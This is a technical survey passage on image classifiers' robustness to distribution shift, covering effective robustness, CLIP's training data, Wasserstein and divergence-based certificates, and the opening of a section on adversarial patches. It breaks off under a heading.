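Comparing accuracy on shifted images alone gives a misleading picture of robustness, because a network that does better on the original test set usually does better on the new one as well. Taori and colleagues therefore fit a curve β to ordinary ImageNet networks, which gives the accuracy to expect on the shifted set for each accuracy on the original set. The effective robustness of a classifier f is whatever it scores above that:

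ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is accuracy on the original test set and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one.

The line that Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNetV2 predicts 68.6% accuracy on that test set for a network with 80% accuracy on the original images. If the network actually scores 72%, its effective robustness is the difference, 3.4 points. Taori and colleagues compare two hypothetical networks, one falling from 80% to 75% and the other from 90% to 76%. Measured against the same line, the first has an effective robustness of 6.4 points and the second has −3.7, even though the second is more accurate on both test sets.

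A high ρ is not useful if the method that produced it makes the classifier much less accurate. Suppose a training method lowers a network's accuracy from 80% to 60% on the original test set and from 68.6% to 50% on the shifted one. The line predicts 46.4% shifted accuracy for the new network, so its effective robustness is 3.6 points, even though its shifted accuracy fell by 18.6 points. Taori and colleagues call the change in acc₂ relative robustness, which here is −18.6 points. They ask for both effective and relative robustness to be positive.

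### 204 networks in 213 conditions

Taori and colleagues used these measures to test 204 ImageNet networks in 213 conditions, making about a billion predictions. The networks included 78 with standard training, 86 with a method meant to improve robustness, and 30 trained on much more data than the usual 1.3 million images.

Standard networks followed their trend closely on ImageNetV2 (r² of 1.00) and ObjectNet (0.95), and all of them lost accuracy on ImageNetV2. The special methods rarely raised a network above the trend, though adversarial training did so on the stricter video score. Robustness to corruptions also predicted effective robustness poorly on ImageNetV2 (correlation of 0.24) and ObjectNet (about zero), though the correlation reached 0.61 and 0.52 on the central frames of the two video sets. Training on one kind of corruption did not reliably help even with other corruptions.

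More training data gave some accurate networks small gains on the four sets of newly collected photographs and central video frames. These included 2.1 points for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes and 1.5 for networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures. EfficientNet-L2, which used 300 million extra images, lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, less than the 8.6 the trend predicted, but another network trained on the same images had an effective robustness of −0.23. Gains on ImageNet-R were much larger, up to 29.1 points, but again not for every network trained on extra data.

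The number of training images does not seem to affect how accuracy on one test set relates to accuracy on the other. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on random fractions of ImageNet, down to one thirty-second, accuracy fell on both test sets but the networks stayed on the same line. They also stayed on it when the number of classes was cut from 1000 to 125.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested algorithms that train on several distributions and are designed to exploit the differences between them. Across seven datasets, it found that ordinary training did as well as any of these algorithms when carried out carefully.

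### Why accuracies fall on a line

Effective robustness is only meaningful if there is a trend to measure it from. Miller and colleagues looked for such a trend across a much wider range of tasks, using more than 3,000 trained models, including nearest-neighbour classifiers and other methods older than deep networks. They found nearly straight lines on the probit scale for several new versions of the CIFAR-10 test set (R² above 0.99), for CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog (0.990) and for satellite photographs taken years after the training images (0.984). Changing a model's size or training time moved the model along the line.

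They explain how this can happen with a simple model. Images of class y, which is +1 or −1, scatter around the point yμ with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. A linear classifier returns the sign of θ·x, and θ can be taken to have length 1. For an image of the +1 class, θ·x is then normal with mean θ·μ and standard deviation σ, so it is positive with probability Φ(θ·μ/σ). In other words,

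Φ⁻¹(acc_D) = θ·μ/σ.

Now let the shift shrink or stretch μ by a factor α, add a step of length β in a random direction Δ, and multiply the noise by γ. The same calculation gives

Φ⁻¹(acc_D′) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(acc_D) + (β/(γσ)) θ·Δ.

In d dimensions, a random direction Δ is almost orthogonal to any θ chosen without knowledge of Δ, and θ·Δ is typically about 1/√d, or 0.003 when d = 100,000. The last term is therefore close to zero, and every linear classifier lies near one line of slope α/γ. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, an accuracy of 95% falls to about 87.5%, and an accuracy of 80% falls to about 72%.

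In this model, the effect of a natural shift on accuracy is predictable because the shift's direction does not depend on the classifier. An attacker who knows θ can instead choose Δ = −θ, which makes the last term more than 300 times its typical size, and classifiers with equal accuracy on D may then differ widely in accuracy under the shift. Training on other data can also make a classifier more accurate under a natural shift than the pattern predicts, if those data carry information about Δ.

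Miller and colleagues found several real exceptions:

- In Camelyon17, a set of tissue images, the task is to spot tumours in samples from a hospital that supplied no training data. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is guessing, to 95%. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove the spread.
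- On CIFAR-10 images with ordinary Gaussian noise, R² was only 0.44. The model suggests a cause, since such noise changes the relative spread of the data in different directions. When they used noise with the same covariance as the images themselves, R² rose to 0.93.
- For iWildCam, models trained from scratch fitted their line loosely (0.536), while models first trained on ImageNet followed a different and tighter one (0.881). With another split of the data the trend was less regular.

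A test score from the original hospitals may therefore be almost no help in choosing a network for a new hospital. For the satellite images, the equivalent score would have predicted the networks' ranking well.

Miller and colleagues also tested ImageNet-trained networks on CIFAR-10 classes without training them on CIFAR-10. These networks lost less accuracy between the old and new CIFAR-10 test sets than the usual line predicts, which suggests that some of the usual loss comes from fitting the CIFAR-10 training images. They still lost some accuracy, so the new images must also be harder for current methods.

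### CLIP and its captions

The first large departure from the ImageNet lines came in 2021 with CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. One network turns images into vectors and another does the same for text. Training moves each image's vector closer to that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares its vector with those of short texts such as "a photo of a goldfish", one for each class, and picks the class whose text is closest. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training on the benchmark's labelled images.

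*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that CLIP models' accuracy falls by 6 percentage points from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, compared with 12 for most ImageNet networks. A small CLIP model scores 63.4% on ImageNet and 56.0% on ImageNetV2. The linear fit to standard models predicts 50.2% on ImageNetV2, so the model's effective robustness is about 5.8 points, well above any result in the earlier tests on that dataset.

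CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways at once, and Fang and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these differences. Their main experiment used 463,622 ImageNet training images for which they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags from Flickr. They trained one network on these images with the captions, as in CLIP, and another of the same type on the same images with ordinary class labels. Both networks fell on roughly the same line relating accuracy under shift to standard accuracy. Starting from CLIP's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

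They also tested the reverse case, using 15 million captioned Flickr pictures on which CLIP-style training does produce effective robustness. They first trained on the pictures alone, then kept the 11% whose text named exactly one ImageNet class and trained an ordinary classifier on those labels. The classifier reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP-style training, and its effective robustness was similar. Neither changing the wording of the class descriptions nor using other training methods that compare pairs of images helped beyond what a loss of accuracy would produce by itself.

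Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from the variety of its training images, and that captions matter because they make it easy to collect varied images without labelling them. The controlled comparison is convincing for the networks tested, but those networks were weak. The best caption-trained network reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, and captions might contribute something at higher accuracy. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the source of CLIP's robustness an open question.

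The advantage is also easy to lose during fine-tuning, which means training a pre-trained network further on the benchmark's own data. Fang and colleagues cite work by Andreassen and colleagues in which effective robustness fell almost steadily as fine-tuning went on.

### Sketches in the training data

If the variety of its training images explains its robustness, CLIP may already have been trained on the kinds of images that count as "shifted" relative to ImageNet. Sketches, for example, are outside ImageNet's distribution but common on the web.

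In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, compared with 0.04% in the ImageNet training set. Similarity clearly affected accuracy, since a CLIP network trained on LAION correctly classified up to 69% of sketches with a duplicate in LAION and 35% of those without a similar counterpart.

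To measure the effect, they started with a half-size version of LAION, with redundant images removed, and added the ImageNet training set. For each test image, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that one. They then retrained CLIP from scratch. The last row of the table shows the result of doing this for all six test sets together, which removed about 12 million of the 201 million images.

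| Training data | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 63.4% | 56.0% | 42.3% | 69.2% | 44.1% | 31.4% |
| Reduced LAION with ImageNet | 68.7% | 59.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% | 44.0% | 23.3% |
| The same without close matches | 68.1% | 58.6% | 44.1% | 67.9% | 44.4% | 22.2% |

Removing training images that closely matched test images lowered CLIP's accuracy by six points on sketches and five on renditions, and left it almost unchanged on ObjectNet. When only the matches for ImageNet-Sketch were removed, CLIP scored 44.8% on that test set, while the trend for ImageNet networks of equal accuracy predicts about 14%. Close matches therefore explain a small part of CLIP's lead.

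But this procedure removes only close matches, so most sketches stay in the data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) set out to remove all images in that style. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, trained classifiers on most of these labels, and ran them on the reduced collection. At least 7.9% of its images, or 16 million, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of the ImageNet training set. Renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the data from the previous experiment, after all close matches had been removed.

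They then trained CLIP on 57 million images that the classifier had labeled natural with high confidence. This CLIP model did much worse on renditions, and they conclude that web data "merely creates the illusion" of generalization to new domains.

This is strong evidence for sketches and paintings. Its implications are less clear for ObjectNet and ImageNetV2, which contain ordinary photographs. Photographs from unusual angles are harder to filter cleanly out of a web collection than drawings are. In the 2023 experiment, LAION was also no closer to these two sets than ImageNet is, so CLIP's lead on ImageNetV2, at least, seems to need another explanation.

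Whether this matters to a user depends on the images they want to classify. The network has seen many drawings, so someone who wants to classify drawings need not worry. A hospital with a new staining method can't rely on such prior exposure, because the web probably has few images of that kind.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

CLIP-type networks have since become much more accurate on all these sets. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a network from Meta has an average zero-shot accuracy of 86.6% over ImageNet, ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. *IronViT*, published in September 2026, finds that Meta's network and SigLIP2, a similar one from Google, still have the best zero-shot averages among the networks it compares on the same sets without ObjectNet. The networks compared in *TuringViT* (2026) score between 75.3% and 84.4%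 on ObjectNet and between 69.8% and 75.5% on sketches.

The gap between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 accuracy has hardly closed, though the averages don't show this. An intermediate version of Meta's network scored 83.3% on ImageNet and 77.8% on ImageNetV2, a loss of 5.5 points, compared with about 6 for the CLIP models of 2021. Its 85.8% on ObjectNet can't be compared directly with its ImageNet score, because the ObjectNet test uses only the 113 classes the two datasets share, while the ImageNet test uses 1000. A fair comparison would restrict the ImageNet test to the same 113 classes, as Taori and colleagues did.

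Bolya and colleagues also give some reason to doubt that the training images alone determine accuracy under distribution shift. They kept a collection of 2.3 billion captioned images fixed and changed the training procedure and some details of the network. Using larger images at the end of training added 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.4 on the six-set average, and random cropping, flipping and changes of brightness and colour added 2.4 on ObjectNet. These are gains in accuracy, not in effective robustness. Some of the sets, especially ImageNet-A, have steep trend lines, so an ordinary improvement on ImageNet would also raise the average by more than the ImageNet score.

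The strongest general-purpose systems still lose accuracy on newer tests that include shifted data, though these tests are less like photo classification. *AdaLoop* (2026) uses 24 kinds of visual puzzle, such as counting points, completing jigsaws and folding shapes, and scores each system on an in-distribution and an out-of-distribution set.

| System | In distribution | Out of distribution | Drop in points | Drop on the probit scale |
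|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 92.6% | 80.6% | 12.0 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 87.6% | 73.0% | 14.6 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 71.3% | 48.7% | 22.6 | 0.59 |

Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash score near 30% on the first set and below 15% on the second. The best system loses the fewest percentage points, but the three losses are nearly equal on the probit scale, as they would be if all three systems lay on one line. Three systems are too few to establish a line. They also answered without training on the puzzles, so their scores may have dropped because the second set is harder for everyone rather than because they had fitted the first.

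## Certificates for a shifted distribution

A classifier could lose more accuracy on the next test set than it did on those already measured. Researchers therefore let an adversary choose a distribution D′ from some neighbourhood of the original distribution D, and look for a lower bound on the classifier's accuracy that holds for every D′ in that neighbourhood. The bound is on average accuracy, so it can hold even if the predictions for many individual images change.

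### An average budget instead of a limit per image

The usual neighbourhood of a distribution D is the Wasserstein ball of radius ε, which contains every distribution whose Wasserstein distance from D is at most ε. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance between paired examples, over all ways of pairing the examples of one distribution with those of the other. Suppose D consists of two equally likely one-pixel images with values 0.2 and 0.6, and D′ of two with values 0.3 and 0.6. Pairing 0.2 with 0.3 and 0.6 with 0.6 gives an average distance of 0.05, and the other pairing gives 0.35, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.05.

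An l_p certificate covers changes up to a fixed size in each image, but a Wasserstein ball limits only the average change. With a radius of 0.1, an adversary can change every image by 0.1, or change one image in ten by 1.0 and leave the others alone. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) describes how an adversary would skip images that the classifier already gets wrong or that would need a very large change to be misclassified, and change only the vulnerable ones.

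Limiting the average change instead of the change to each image can make a large difference. Suppose a classifier gets every image right, 30% of the images need a change of 0.2 before the prediction changes, and the rest need a change of 1.0. With a limit of 0.1 per image, the attacker can't change any predictions. With a limit of 0.1 on the average, changing the predictions for the vulnerable 30% uses 0.06, and the remaining 0.04 is enough for another 4% of the images. Accuracy falls to 66%, which *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) would call the classifier's Wasserstein robust accuracy at this radius. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) explains that the per-image limit is the special case where the distance between distributions is measured by the largest movement instead of the average.

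Per-image certificates imply a weak bound on accuracy when the adversary's budget limits only the average change per image. If the average change is at most 0.1, the adversary can change at most 20% of the images by more than 0.5. The smoothed ImageNet classifier of Cohen and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5, so it keeps at least 29% accuracy under any such shift.

A guarantee about the average is useful to an operator who processes a stream of images and cares about the overall error rate, but it offers little protection for any particular image. With 10,000 images, an average budget of 0.1 lets an attacker change one image by 1000 if the others are unchanged, which is more than enough to replace it with a different picture. An attacker who needs to get only one picture past a filter can therefore succeed without violating the guarantee.

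### Smoothing with random colour shifts

Kumar and colleagues obtain their certificates by randomly transforming each input before the network classifies it. Their main example is a colour shift with parameters θ = (θ_R, θ_G, θ_B). It multiplies the red, green and blue values of an image by 2^θ_R, 2^θ_G and 2^θ_B respectively, then divides everything by the largest resulting value. For instance, the parameters (1, −1, 0) double the red values and halve the green values before the division.

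The distance between two images is the l_2 norm of the smallest θ that turns one into the other. The distance is infinite if no colour shift does this or if the images have different labels.

To classify an image, the smoothed classifier draws each parameter from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, applies the resulting colour shift and runs the network once. One run is enough because the guarantee covers only average accuracy, whereas ordinary randomized smoothing takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image. The prediction is random, so each image counts towards accuracy in proportion to its probability of being classified correctly.

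The method requires that shifting an image by θ₁ and then by θ₂ gives the same result as shifting it once by θ₁ + θ₂. Colour shifts meet this requirement because multiplying powers of two adds their exponents, and the final division removes any common factor left over from the first step. As in the earlier brightness example, a shift already applied to the image only moves the distribution of random parameters.

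The theorem is that the smoothed classifier's accuracies on D and on any D′ within Wasserstein distance ε differ by at most ψ(ε). For normally distributed noise,

ψ(ε) = erf(ε / (2√2 σ)) = 2Φ(ε / (2σ)) − 1,

where erf is the error function and Φ is again the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

The proof has three steps:

- Take one image from D and its partner from D′, at a distance d. Their clouds of randomly shifted copies overlap. The total variation between two clouds is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event, and for normal noise it is ψ(d). One such event is that the network gives the right label, so its probability differs by at most ψ(d).
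- Average over all the pairs. The two accuracies then differ by at most the average of ψ(d).
- The function ψ is concave, meaning that it rises steeply at first and then flattens. The average of ψ(d) is therefore at most ψ of the average distance (Jensen's inequality), and the average distance is at most ε.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the smoothed classifier has 90% accuracy on D. For ε = 0.1, ψ is 0.080, so accuracy is at least 82% on every distribution in the ball. For ε = 0.5, ψ is 0.383 and the guarantee falls to about 52%. It reaches zero when ε is about 1.64.

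Under this bound, smoothing also removes the attacker's advantage from concentrating the budget. Shifting every image by 0.1 could lower accuracy by up to 8.0 points, while shifting one image in ten by 1.0 could lower it by at most a tenth of ψ(1.0), or 6.8 points.

The actual loss is usually smaller than ψ(ε), because the theorem allows for the worst possible behaviour on every image. By the formula for randomized smoothing, a shift of 0.1 at σ = 0.5 can lower a success probability of 99% only to 98.3%. A drop of 8 points is possible only for images on which the network is right about 54% of the time. Doubling the noise level σ to 1 would raise the guarantee at ε = 0.5 from 52% to 70%, if the network still reached 90% accuracy with the stronger noise.

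### Colour, hue and brightness on CIFAR-10

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-110. They estimated the smoothed accuracy from 100,000 samples, took the 99.9% lower confidence limit and subtracted ψ(ε). This took about 25 seconds for the whole distribution, whereas Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds for each ImageNet image. CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images, so the samples presumably include several noisy copies of each one. In that case, the confidence limit accounts for the randomness of the noise but not fully for the choice of images.

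For hue shifts of any size, certified accuracy was 87.9%. The random transformation rotates all hues by an angle drawn uniformly from the whole colour wheel. A hue-shifted image therefore produces the same distribution of random copies as the original, so ψ is zero. Kumar and colleagues found a similar method for colour shifts, which picks one of the three colour channels at random, rescales it and sets the other two to zero. This gave a certified accuracy of 87.1% for shifts of any size.

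Both results depend on withholding information from the network. A classifier that never receives reliable hue information cannot make errors by relying on it, but the method suits only tasks in which colour does not determine the label.

With normal noise, the guarantee shrinks as the colour shift grows. In one comparison, Kumar and colleagues used σ = 10, for which a shift of size 1, enough to double one channel, lowers the guarantee by at most 4 points. Noise this strong often makes one channel more than a hundred times as bright as the others, so it comes close to picking a channel at random. For brightness and saturation, they drew two parameters uniformly between 0 and 12. With this noise, ψ(ε) is ε/12, so each unit of shift lowers the guarantee by up to 8.3 points.

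For small shifts, the certified accuracy was often higher than an undefended network's accuracy on shifted images. It was also fairly close to that of a network trained on randomly transformed images but used without random inputs. Both comparisons favour the networks without certificates, because Kumar and colleagues tested those networks on random shifts rather than the worst ones.

The theorem also covers changes to individual pixels if the distance is the l_2 norm and the noise is ordinary pixel noise. In this setting, Kumar and colleagues tested an undefended network against an attacker who altered an image only if a perturbation below a chosen size could fool the network. The smoothed network's certified accuracy was well above the undefended network's accuracy under this attack.

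Because the bound works in both directions, it also limits how far someone can make a dataset "unlearnable". The owner of a photo collection may perturb the pictures slightly so that a network trained on them does well on other perturbed pictures but badly on clean ones. If the average perturbation is at most ε, a smoothed network's accuracy on clean pictures is at least its accuracy on perturbed validation pictures minus ψ(ε). Kumar and colleagues had to assume that the owner perturbs each picture independently, using a model trained beforehand on other data. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the smoothed network did about equally well on perturbed and clean pictures, but the smoothing noise substantially reduced its accuracy on both.

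### Lipschitz constants and a price on movement

An older kind of bound uses Lipschitz constants and does not need random inputs. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than L times d. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization* (2026) shows that when the input distribution shifts, the average of such a function changes by at most L times the average distance the inputs move. Accuracy has no finite Lipschitz constant, since a prediction jumps from right to wrong at the boundary between two classes. The bound therefore has to use the loss or some other continuous output of the network.

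The difficulty is that L must hold at the steepest point in the space of images. Multiplying the constants of the network's layers gives a simple bound on L. If each of 20 layers can double a distance, the product is about a million, and the loss could change by about 100,000 for an average shift of 0.1. Kumar and colleagues describe the constants of deep networks as extremely large but do not measure any. By contrast, a smoothed classifier's success probability has a Lipschitz constant of about 0.4/σ for any network, which is 0.8 when σ = 0.5.

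Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, avoid a global Lipschitz constant for the loss and change the training instead. They would like to find the network parameters that minimise the average loss on the worst distribution within a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ. This is intractable for deep networks and an arbitrary ρ, so they replace the budget with a price γ per unit of movement. For each training example z₀, the adversary looks for the example z with the highest penalised loss,

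loss(z) − γ c(z, z₀),

where c is the cost of moving z₀ to z, typically a squared distance. The training step then reduces the loss at the z it has found.

Every choice of the penalty γ gives an upper bound on the worst-case average loss. Within the ball, the adversary's average transport cost is at most ρ, so the average penalty is at most γρ. The worst-case average loss is therefore at most γρ plus the average, over the data points, of the highest penalised loss for each point. Sinha and colleagues state the stronger Lagrangian duality result that the best choice of γ makes this bound equal to the worst-case average loss.

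A one-dimensional example shows why the price has to be high. Suppose the loss near an image has slope g and curvature 2, and moving by a distance t costs t²/2. The net gain is then

gt + t² − γt²/2.

With γ = 12, the gain has a single peak at t = g/10. The adversary moves an image by 0.1 if the slope is 1 and by 0.5 if the slope is 5, so it uses more of the budget on vulnerable images. If γ is below 2, the gain keeps growing with distance and has no peak. In general, the search is easy as long as γ exceeds the largest curvature of the loss, so the method is efficient only for small to moderate shifts.

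The loss must also be smooth. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for networks with ReLU units, whose output has a kink at zero, and they recommend smoother units. Their training method took five to ten times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other kinds of adversarial training. They report that for imperceptible perturbations, their method matched or outperformed methods without guarantees.

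The certificate covers the loss on the whole population, but it can be weak when converted to accuracy. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a wrong answer has a loss of at least ln 2, or 0.69, because the network gave the true class a probability of at most one half. If the average penalised loss is 0.30, γ is 12 and ρ is 0.01, the worst-case loss is at most 0.42, which guarantees only that at most 61% of the answers are wrong.

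### A divergence ball around the training sample

Sampling error can be treated in the same way, with chance choosing the training sample and an adversary choosing which distribution it came from. The appropriate neighbourhood is different, because a small sample mostly has the wrong proportions of things. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures such differences. If P gives probability p_i to outcome i and Q gives it q_i,

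KL(P, Q) = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i).

Suppose images are either easy or hard, and 100 of 1000 training images are hard. The true share of hard images is probably close to 10%, but it could be higher. With two kinds of image, the probability that the divergence between sample and truth exceeds r is at most 2 exp(−rn). Setting this bound to 0.05 gives r = 0.0037, and the ball of that radius contains all shares from 7.6% to 12.8%. A classifier that is right on 95% of easy images and 50% of hard ones has an accuracy of 90.5% on the sample's mix of images and at least 89.2% for every share in the ball.

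The ball depends only on the data, so the bound holds for every classifier at once, including one trained on the same 1000 images, for which Hoeffding's bound fails.

Hardly any photograph occurs twice, however. If the true distribution is continuous, it gives each training image a probability of zero, which makes the KL divergence from the sample infinite. Bennouna and colleagues point out that a plain KL ball around the sample then contains the true distribution with probability zero, no matter how large its radius. The ball therefore has to be expanded slightly by letting the training images move a little before their proportions change.

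### Perturbation, poisoning and sampling error in one loss

Bennouna and colleagues combine this ball with two kinds of attack. One attacker perturbs the test images within a permitted set N, such as an l_p ball. Another has poisoned the training data by altering up to a share α of it, for example by flipping labels. Starting from the training sample, their adversary may

- move every training image within N;
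- replace a share α of the sample with anything at all;
- choose any distribution whose KL divergence from the result is at most r.

The holistic robust (HR) loss is the average loss on the worst distribution the adversary can reach. When α and r are both zero, it is the ordinary adversarial training loss.

The algorithm makes an adversarial example from each image in a batch, as adversarial training does, and then solves a small optimization problem to give the examples with the highest losses more weight. With r = 0.1 and α = 0, the adversary can take 9.5% of the weight evenly from all the examples and put it on the one with the highest loss. Reweighting adds little time on larger networks. One pass through CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 took 2.75 minutes, compared with 2.60 for adversarial training.

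The following error rates on CIFAR-10 are averages over ten trials. The attack perturbed the test images by up to 0.1 in l_2 norm. To simulate scarce data, the networks were trained on a random quarter of the training set. Poisoning flipped 10% of the labels.

| Condition | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | HR training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 9.4% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| Test images attacked | 35.4% | 20.2% | 18.5% |
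| Scarce data, poisoning | 28.8% | 30.1% | 25.3% |
| Scarce data, test images attacked | 43.9% | 33.8% | 33.0% |
| Scarce data, poisoning, test images attacked | 52.2% | 40.6% | 36.6% |

HR training had the lowest error in every row, but its lead over adversarial training was only 0.8 points when data were scarce and unpoisoned. The lead was larger with poisoned labels, against which adversarial training has no defence. Because Bennouna and colleagues chose α, r and N with a validation set, HR training could reduce to simpler methods that are special cases of it. One of these tied with it in the first row and another in the third.

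HR training also reduced robust overfitting. In a repeat of Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, accuracy under attack fell from a peak of 53.2% to 46.1% by the end of standard adversarial training, and from 52.2% to 50.4% with the HR loss. Early stopping still did better, at 53.1%. Bennouna and colleagues argue that early stopping may be unreliable on smaller datasets, because accuracy changes quickly around the best epoch.

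Their theorem states that, with high probability, the HR loss on the training data is at least as large as the expected loss on new, attacked images. It holds for all settings of the network's parameters at once and, unlike the certificate of Sinha and colleagues, does not depend on how many parameters there are. It requires that the poisoned share is below α and that the attack stays strictly inside N. The probability of failure is at most

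(4/δ)^m exp(−rn),

where δ is the margin left for inflating the ball and m is the number of balls of radius δ needed to cover all possible images.

For photographs, m is enormous. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the same term in its theorem and acknowledges that m grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. It argues, however, that real images occupy far fewer dimensions than they have pixel values, and cites estimates of about 13 for MNIST, 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet.

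This helps much less than it seems to. Even with a generous δ of 0.25, which corresponds to cubes with sides of 0.5, covering a 26-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 takes 2^26, or about 67 million, smaller cubes. With 50,000 training images, r would have to exceed 3,700 before the bound on the failure probability dropped below 1. Bennouna and colleagues used values of r from 0.05 to 0.25 in their experiments on sampling error. At 3,700, the adversary could put practically all the weight on the worst possible image. The experiments therefore support the method better than the bound does. Of the methods tested, only HR had a training loss that stayed above its loss on attacked test images.

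Liu and colleagues keep the KL ball but replace the per-image limit with a Wasserstein ball, which again limits the adversary's average perturbation. Their bound for an attack of size ε on new images requires training with a limit slightly larger than ε. They report that the combined method significantly reduces robust overfitting, which Wasserstein training alone does not prevent.

### New photographs and changing labels

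Wasserstein and divergence balls exclude different shifts. A KL ball excludes any distribution that produces images the original never produces. If every photograph becomes 1% darker, the change is too small to notice, but the new images may have no overlap with the old ones. In that case, the KL divergence is infinite and the total variation is 1, its maximum. The Wasserstein distance remains small because each image has moved only slightly.

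With fixed labels, however, a Wasserstein ball contains only distributions with the same class proportions as D, because Kumar and colleagues set the distance between images with different labels to infinity. The earlier example, in which most of the deer leave for the winter, therefore lies outside the ball, whatever its radius. A KL ball of radius 0.83 contains that example, but it also contains distributions on which the same classifier's accuracy is only 23%, compared with 66% on the winter pictures.

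One way to relax the assumption about labels is to treat a label change as a finite distance. *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* (2026), on training by several parties who do not pool their data, adds κ to the distance whenever the labels differ. With κ = 2 and an average budget of 0.1, the adversary can change up to 5% of the labels if it leaves the images unchanged. Someone still has to choose κ, and the right value may be quite different for confusing two species of deer than for confusing a deer with a lorry.

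*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) accounts for both sampling error and a later shift when correcting a safety threshold calibrated on a finite sample. The correction is the sum of two separate terms, one for the sample size and one, η, for the largest amount by which any value may shift, but the user must know η in advance.

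Choosing the distance is harder still for natural shifts. Colour shifts have a formula, but Kumar and colleagues leave changes such as weather and facial expressions to future research because fixed distance functions may not describe them well. Changing the colours of an old photograph cannot produce most of the photographs in a new set such as ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet, so the colour-shift distance between the old and new sets is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

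Pixel distance is always finite, but it is too large to be useful here. The earlier figure for two CIFAR-10 photographs was an average l_2 distance of 5.5. Guaranteeing a loss of at most ten points at that distance would require smoothing noise with a standard deviation of about 22. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, so no network could recognize anything in images with that much noise.

An operator also cannot reliably measure ε by comparing old and new photographs. Even when two finite sets come from the same distribution, so that the true Wasserstein distance is zero, they look far apart in pixel distance because few images in one have a close match in the other. The operator therefore has to justify ε from knowledge of what causes the shift, such as the range of colour errors in a new camera.

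## How adversarial patches are made and how they fare when printed

An adversarial patch replaces a small region of an image and leaves the rest unchanged. An attacker can print one as a sticker, and the same sticker may work in many scenes.

### A small region with free contents

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, describe the patch with a mask P, a grid the size of the image that has a 1 at every pixel inside the patch and a 0 everywhere else. If x is the original image and z holds whatever contents the attacker likes, the patched image is

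x′ = (1 − P) ⊙ x + P ⊙ z,

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. For a row of three grey pixels (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the mask (0, 0, 1) and contents of 0.9 give (0.5, 0.5, 0.9). The attacker chooses both the contents and the mask, usually from all squares of a given size. As in the l_p game, success may mean any wrong label or a particular one. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker usually makes the patch on other networks and hopes that it transfers.

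A 32 by 32 pixel patch covers 1024 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, or about 2%, and contains 3072 colour values. If each value moves from one end of its range to the other, the change has an l_infinity norm of 1 and an l_2 norm of √3072, or about 55.

No certificate for an l_p ball can usefully cover such a change. The l_infinity ball of radius 1 around any image contains every possible image. In the l_2 norm, randomized smoothing can certify a radius of at most about 3.8σ, as noted earlier, so a radius of 55 would require noise with a standard deviation of at least 14.5, which would make any image unrecognizable.

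The patch attacker has little freedom in where to place the patch. A 32 by 32 square fits into a 224 by 224 image in only 193², or 37,249, positions. A defender can work through them systematically, and patch defences exploit this.

The patch is visible, but a person who sees a banana next to a strange sticker still calls the picture a banana. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) point out that many systems run without anyone checking each input, and that people who do notice a patch may mistake it for art.

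A patch can change an image's correct label in two ways. It may cover the object, which happens easily if the object is a distant bird. It may also count as an object itself. If the patch is a good photograph of a toaster, "toaster" is a fair label for part of the scene, and ImageNet's rule of one label per image doesn't settle which object the label should name. Experiments therefore need to control for both cases.

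### Training one patch for many scenes

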